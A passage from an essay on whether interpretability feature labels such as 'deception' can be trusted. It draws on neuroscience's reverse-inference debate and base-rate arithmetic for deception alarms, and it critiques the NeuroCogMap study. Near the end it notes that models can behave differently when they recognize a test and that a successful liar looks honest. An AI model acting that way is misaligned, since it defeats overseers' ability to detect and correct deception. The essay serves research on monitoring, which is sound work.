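The area was active in 19 percent of the language comparisons and 8.5 percent of the others, a ratio of 2.3. If a task was equally likely to involve language or not, seeing the area active would raise the probability that it did from 0.5 to 0.69. By a common convention, a ratio between 1 and 3 counts as weak evidence, and one above 10 as strong. Even 0.69 is too high for this database, because only 27 percent of its comparisons concerned language. Of the 365 comparisons that activated the area, 199 did not concern language.

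One of the best-supported labels in neuroscience is therefore a poor guide to what a person in a scanner is doing. Part of the problem is the size of the area. The ratio rose to 4.5 for a cube 4 millimeters wide and fell to 1.7 for a cube 40 millimeters wide. Broca's area, as researchers often outline it, has about the volume of a 28-millimeter cube.

### The same sum for a feature

Suppose that the "deception" feature is active on 80 percent of the passages that involve deception and on 2 percent of those that don't. That is a ratio of 40, far better than Broca's area. Suppose also that 1 passage in 1,000 involves deception. Then 100,000 passages include 100 deceptive ones, of which 80 activate the feature, and 99,900 others, of which 1,998 activate it too:

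$$\frac{80}{80+1998}\approx 0.04$$

When the feature is active, its label is right about 4 percent of the time. The activity is strong evidence of deception, but deception is so rare that it remains unlikely. For the label to be right half the time, the feature would have to be active on only about 0.08 percent of the passages without deception.

With a prior of one half, the answer would have been 98 percent. Brain researchers sometimes use this prior. *Systems-level decoding reveals the cognitive and behavioral profile*, a study of a region in the parietal lobe, used a program that fixes the prior at 0.5 for every term, which makes common and rare terms comparable. That is reasonable for ranking terms, but it would badly mislead anyone who read the result as the chance that an alarm is correct.

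Poldrack suggests two ways to improve a reverse inference, and both also apply to features. One is to raise the prior by using the feature only where deception is fairly likely. If 1 conversation in 10 involves deception, the same feature is right 82 percent of the time it activates. The other is to combine several areas, or several features. If a second feature had the same rates and its errors were independent of the first's, deception would be present in 62 percent of the passages that activated both. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, though, because a spy novel scene that wrongly activates one "deception" feature may well activate the other.

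### What researchers can measure, and what they still have to decide

Brain researchers can only estimate these rates from the studies their colleagues chose to run and managed to publish. *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2016) describes Neurosynth, a database of these studies. It covers more than 10,000 of them because a program automatically collects each article's words and reported coordinates, but the program can't reliably tell whether a reported change was an increase or a decrease in blood flow.

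In a network, anyone with the activations can count how many of the tokens that activate a feature fit its label. Bricken and colleagues did this for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of their text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. A feature can therefore be selective enough that its activity usually indicates the labelled category, even when that category is very rare. Such counts are an advantage over brain imaging, and researchers could publish them much more often than they do.

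The counts hold only for the text they come from. In a collection of crime novels where 1 passage in 5 involves deception, the imagined feature would be right 91 percent of the time when it was active. In software manuals, with perhaps 1 such passage in 100,000, it would be right 0.04 percent of the time. Both figures assume that the feature is still active on 80 percent of deceptive passages and 2 percent of others. Those rates may also change with the text. Dorrell's feature for islands and beaches, for example, was also active on indented code. An alarm's reliability depends on the counts for the conversations it will monitor, which may be quite unlike the training text.

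Someone also has to decide what counts as deception, whereas a program can recognize Arabic letters. It is not always clear whether to include a bluff at poker, a surprise party, a misleading advertisement in which every sentence is true, or a villain's lies in a story the user asked for. These decisions change the rates, and they can't be made by measuring the network.

Once the concept is defined, a person or a language model still has to apply the definition to thousands of passages, and small errors matter when the concept is rare. Suppose a judge finds all 100 deceptive passages in the 100,000 but also marks 1 percent of the others as deceptive. The judge has then marked 1,099 passages, 999 of which are honest. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to when the feature is active, it will be active on about 100 of the 1,099. Researchers could easily discard a good label because the feature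 would appear to be active on 9 percent of deceptive passages when the true figure is 80 percent.

The choice of comparison texts matters just as much. In *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) explain that a program trained to recognize brain activity from right-hand movements would typically also label left-hand movements "right hand". Most of its negative examples involve no hands, so it never has to learn the difference. They therefore also trained on close alternatives, such as right hand against left, or faces against places. Likewise, if researchers compare a "deception" feature only with random web pages, it could be a feature for conflict, secrecy or crime. The informative comparisons are with texts that resemble deception but don't involve it, such as honest mistakes, jokes, kept secrets and quarrels in which everyone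 tells the truth.

### How automatic labels get their scores

Language models do most of the labeling and scoring. In the original method from 2023, GPT-4 wrote a label for every neuron in the model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used only the label and a passage to estimate the neuron's activation at each token. The label's score was the correlation between these estimates and the true activations. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. They add that a high score may partly reflect the estimating model's skill at finding patterns.

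Two later methods, detection and fuzzing, take less compute than estimating every activation. In detection, a language model is given the label and several passages, and picks out the passages where it predicts the feature is active. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some words highlighted and predicts whether the highlights mark the places where the feature is active. The experiments on random networks showed that a feature can score well on such tests even when the network has learned nothing.

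Scores also depend heavily on which active passages go into the test. A test might use 100 passages on which the imagined feature is active and 100 on which it is not, with a judge that never makes a mistake about deception. If the active passages are those with the strongest activations, and all of them involve deception, the label scores 100 percent. If they are a random sample of all active passages, only about 4 of them involve deception. The judge rejects the other 96, so the same label for the same feature scores 52 percent, barely better than guessing.

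Sampling weak activations can show that a label is wrong in either of two ways. Sometimes the weak activations are noise. For the Arabic feature, the share of Arabic was 98 percent at high strengths but only 25 percent where the feature was barely active. Applying the label only above a threshold then makes it more reliable but misses some real cases. In other cases the weak activations have something in common that is hard to see from the strong ones alone. If the "deception" feature were weakly active on surprise parties, magic tricks, sealed bids and children playing hide-and-seek, it would be better described as representing one person knowing what another does not, with lies as the most extreme case.

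None of these scores measures what the model does with the feature. Feldhus and Kopf list a separate family of scores for judging a label by the effects of steering or other interventions, but most labels are based on input texts. The difference matters for deception, because a feature that helps the model follow a story about a con artist and a feature that helps it deceive a user could both be active on texts about lying.

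Researchers could ablate a deception feature to test whether the model uses it to deceive or to understand deception, which a list of passages that activate the feature cannot show. They would need one task in which the model regularly deceives, such as a bluffing game, and another in which it answers questions about a liar in a story. If ablating the feature stops the bluffs but doesn't affect the answers, the model probably uses it to deceive. If the bluffs continue and the answers get worse, the feature has more to do with understanding deception. The experiment would need a matched control, and its results could still mislead if other components compensate for the ablated feature or if the ablation produces unnatural activations.

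### Whether the named functions exist

The remaining assumption, that deception is a real division of what the model does, is the hardest to test. A cognitive ontology is the list of mental functions that a science assumes exist. Poldrack and Yarkoni compare psychology with molecular biology, where two researchers studying the protein DARPP-32 can check its database number to be sure they mean the same thing. Psychologists have nothing like this for attention or self-control. In *The New Phrenology* (2001), a critique of brain imaging, William Uttal complained that a butterfly collector at least has butterflies to sort, while psychologists invent their constructs as they go. *NeuroQuery, comprehensive meta-analysis of human brain mapping* puts the overlap between the terms in existing lists at only 30 percent.

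Cathy Price and Karl Friston raised the problem for brain imaging in 2005. One region at the back of the left temporal lobe is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards, and some researchers had concluded that it identifies the visual forms of words. But other tasks activate it too, including some without written words. Price and Friston argued that a region can take part in several functions, depending on which other regions it interacts with, though its fixed connections limit the range. A good label should name the operation that the region contributes to all of these functions. For this region they proposed "sensorimotor integration". That label fits more of the data, but it would also fit many other regions, so it predicts much less than the label it replaced.

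Michael Anderson went further, arguing from similar findings that evolution and learning keep putting old circuits to new uses, so most brain regions serve many functions from different parts of the traditional list. For example, areas for vision and movement, long considered among the most specialized in the brain, are also active during language tasks. If language is a way of combining parts that also do other things, more searching will not find a single region that does "language".

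Dictionary features may still have this problem, even though an SAE starts without a list of functions. Poldrack and Yarkoni describe a similar approach in brain research, an analysis that broke 9,721 activation maps from Neurosynth into components without using any information about psychology. Most of the components were fairly selective for one or a few topics, such as reward, fear or eye movements, but the topics came from the words in the articles. If a component had reflected a process that no psychologist had thought of, the analysis would still have matched it to the nearest existing topic.

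Varoquaux and colleagues ran into the same limit with careful reverse inference. They used data from 837 participants in 30 imaging studies to build an atlas that successfully predicted which of about twenty terms described the task in studies it had not seen. But the terms, among them "faces", "digits", "left foot" and "language", came mainly from an existing vocabulary, and the researchers kept almost none that appeared in only one study. Successful prediction shows that "language" is a useful category for sorting these tasks, but it cannot show that the brain has a function with the same boundaries.

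The features in a dictionary are in the same position as the Neurosynth components, because their names come from English, through a language model that learned what people usually write about. Othello, a board game with black and white pieces, shows how natural names can fail. A model trained only on lists of Othello moves develops an internal record of the board. Friedman and Duede (2026) recall in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers who searched for this record got very different results depending on whether they classified the squares as black and white, as most people would have done first, or by whose turn it was to move.

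Mistakes are still easier to correct in a dictionary than in Gall's system, provided that somebody looks for them. His faculties determined both which organs he looked for and what he called them, so he could hardly correct one without the other. If the label "deception" turns out to be wrong, the feature keeps its number and direction, and someone can propose another name. That name can be any English phrase, rather than one of 27 faculties.

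### A map of a model's mental faculties

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) goes beyond labeling single features by grouping features into regions like those of a brain atlas and connecting them to named mental capabilities. Its map has the best experimental support of any attempt of this kind so far, so it is a good case for asking what such evidence can establish.

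They built the map as follows:

1. They collected 5,683 papers about language models from major conferences and extracted a list of 45 capabilities, such as verification, ethical reasoning and information retrieval, along with the test datasets that those papers use to measure them.
2. They ran Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter model on these datasets and recorded the features of a Gemma Scope dictionary for every layer, about 426,000 in all.
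3. They dropped features that were active on fewer than 3 percent of the sentences, or that responded too broadly, and clustered the rest into 270 "parcels" of features that tend to be active on the same sentences.
4. A language model gave each parcel a name and a description, based on its keywords, the datasets that activated it and its 50 most activating examples.
5. They linked parcels to capabilities and sorted the capabilities into four levels, from perception to application.

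The clusters come from the model's activity, but almost every other step involves people's assumptions. The map includes only capabilities for which researchers had published tests in 2023 to 2025. The four levels follow Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals for schools. The 3 percent rule excludes most features for rare things, so a good "deception" feature might have been left out of the map.

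Even the number of parcels depends partly on how they are described. Sun and colleagues tried 30 values from 10 to 300 and scored each. Forty percent of the score measured how well the features clustered. The other 60 percent measured how good the parcel descriptions were and how little they repeated one another, mostly as judged by a language model. The choice of 270 therefore partly reflects how easy the parcels were to describe at that number. The researchers say they used these ratings only to choose the level of detail, not as evidence for the map.

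Their best evidence for the names is a prediction test. A language model read the parcels' descriptions and passages from 40 datasets that were not used to build the map, then estimated which parcels would be active. Its estimates were more accurate than with random clusters, neurons or keywords alone. The descriptions are therefore accurate to some degree about which texts activate a parcel, and the result also gives some support to the claim that the parcel is less active on other texts.

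They also amplified parcels, which tended to move the model's answers toward the parcel's description. For each example, however, they took the best result among several steering strengths, and they left out examples where the answer didn't change. A parcel unrelated to its description could look fairly good under these rules, so the result needs a comparison with mismatched descriptions scored the same way. In another test, suppressing the parcels linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers on that capability's datasets more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. This difference was partly built in, because they had used the effects of such interventions to help decide which parcels to link. Half of each link's score came from the similarity in wording between the parcel's description and the capability's.

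On one standard set of harmful requests, the model refused 38.3 percent of the time, and steering with a handful of parcels raised this to 98.6 percent. The parcels that were more active when the model refused included "Legal-Moral Evaluation" and "Privacy and Refusal Engine", while "Illicit Behaviour Processing" was more active when it complied. The researchers chose the parcels by comparing their activity in refusals and in harmful answers, without using the names. Shuffling the names of all 270 parcels beforehand would therefore not have changed the result. The experiment is good evidence that these groups of features control refusal, but hardly any evidence that one of them evaluates morality.

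The results on false answers show how risky reverse inference from a parcel's name would be. The parcel "Country Identification" was more active when the model answered falsely on questions that invite popular misconceptions, but more active when it answered truthfully on plain factual questions, and the two differences were almost the same size. Sun and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of hallucination, one in which the model retrieves facts without checking them and one in which it fails to coordinate its retrieval. That may be right, but it also means that activity in this parcel is evidence of truth or of error depending on the kind of question, much as activity in the insula can accompany disgust or effort.

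A test of the 45 capabilities themselves would have to compare them with other ways of grouping the datasets. Someone could regroup the same datasets at random, or by something superficial such as answer length, then link parcels to these invented capabilities and repeat the suppression experiment. If the invented groups did almost as well, we would learn little about verification or ethical reasoning from the results. Sun and colleagues define their capabilities by the tasks and do not claim that they are faculties. They also warn that the same task label can stand for different processes in people and in models. For example, a person has to remember something read a page ago, while a language model can still access the page. The names on the map omit these qualifications, and readers are more likely to remember the names.

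### Labels that refer to beliefs and intentions

In the ordinary sense, people deceive when they say something they believe is false, intending someone else to believe it. Applying the label "deception" to a model in this sense raises a further complication, because it presupposes that the model has beliefs and intentions, or at least states that work like them. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers cannot establish this by looking inside the model with present methods. They object to labels such as "belief", "desire" and "intention", but not to a label like "Arabic script".

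The main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A defense lawyer may accept that a client is innocent, and argue and plan on that basis, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one situation to the next, while what people accept varies with what is at stake. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones in a model's activations would probably work equally well whether the model believed the true sentences or only accepted them. Researchers would have to change the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does to tell the two apart.

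An example from neuroscience shows that behavior can also direct the search for mechanisms. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric field. Researchers had studied the fish's nervous system by applying signals to the whole body. They realized only after watching the fish hunt that signals from prey are confined to a small area, while whole-body signals resemble communication from other fish. When they applied small, local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Similarly, a researcher who examines a feature only on collected web text could miss what it does in a long conversation.

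Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, meaning tests that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. For the "deception" feature, such a test might have a model make the same false statement as an honest error, as a line in a play, as a mistake it has been told to copy, and as a lie that helps it reach a goal. A feature for deception should be active only for the lie, while a feature for false statements would be active in all four cases.

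Behavior is not always reliable evidence because models can behave differently when they recognize a test, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge. This is why people want a "deception" feature, since a successful liar's behavior looks honest. But Friedman and Duede's argument still holds for the earlier step of establishing what the feature's activity means. That step requires situations where we know whether the model is being deceptive, and we can only know this from its behavior in those situations. Assuming that the feature means the same thing where nobody knows whether the model is being deceptive is a further risk.

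Researchers who label features can accept all this and reply that a label is only a hypothesis. Friedman and Duede allow for this reply, since they expect important results from work on model internals and deny only that such work is the largest part of the explanation. Poldrack likewise valued reverse inference as a source of ideas to test. Even the feature whose label is right 4 percent of the time would be useful in this way. A researcher looking for examples of deception would have to read about 1,000 random passages to find one, but only about 26 passages on which the feature is active.

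The weakness of the reply is that provisional labels tend to become permanent. Poldrack and Yarkoni found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. Most of the researchers who used it probably didn't notice that it implies a theory that the task isolates one mental process called working memory. That theory is in serious doubt for one popular task, yet 99 abstracts call it a working memory task. A label like "deception" could become permanent in the same way once it appears in a public dictionary and other people build alarms on it. Whoever publishes the label could help by also publishing the definition of deception they used, the two rates and the text used to measure them, the near misses that activate the feature, and what happened when they ablated it. The next user could then see from any blank entry which of the label's claims nobody has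 tested.
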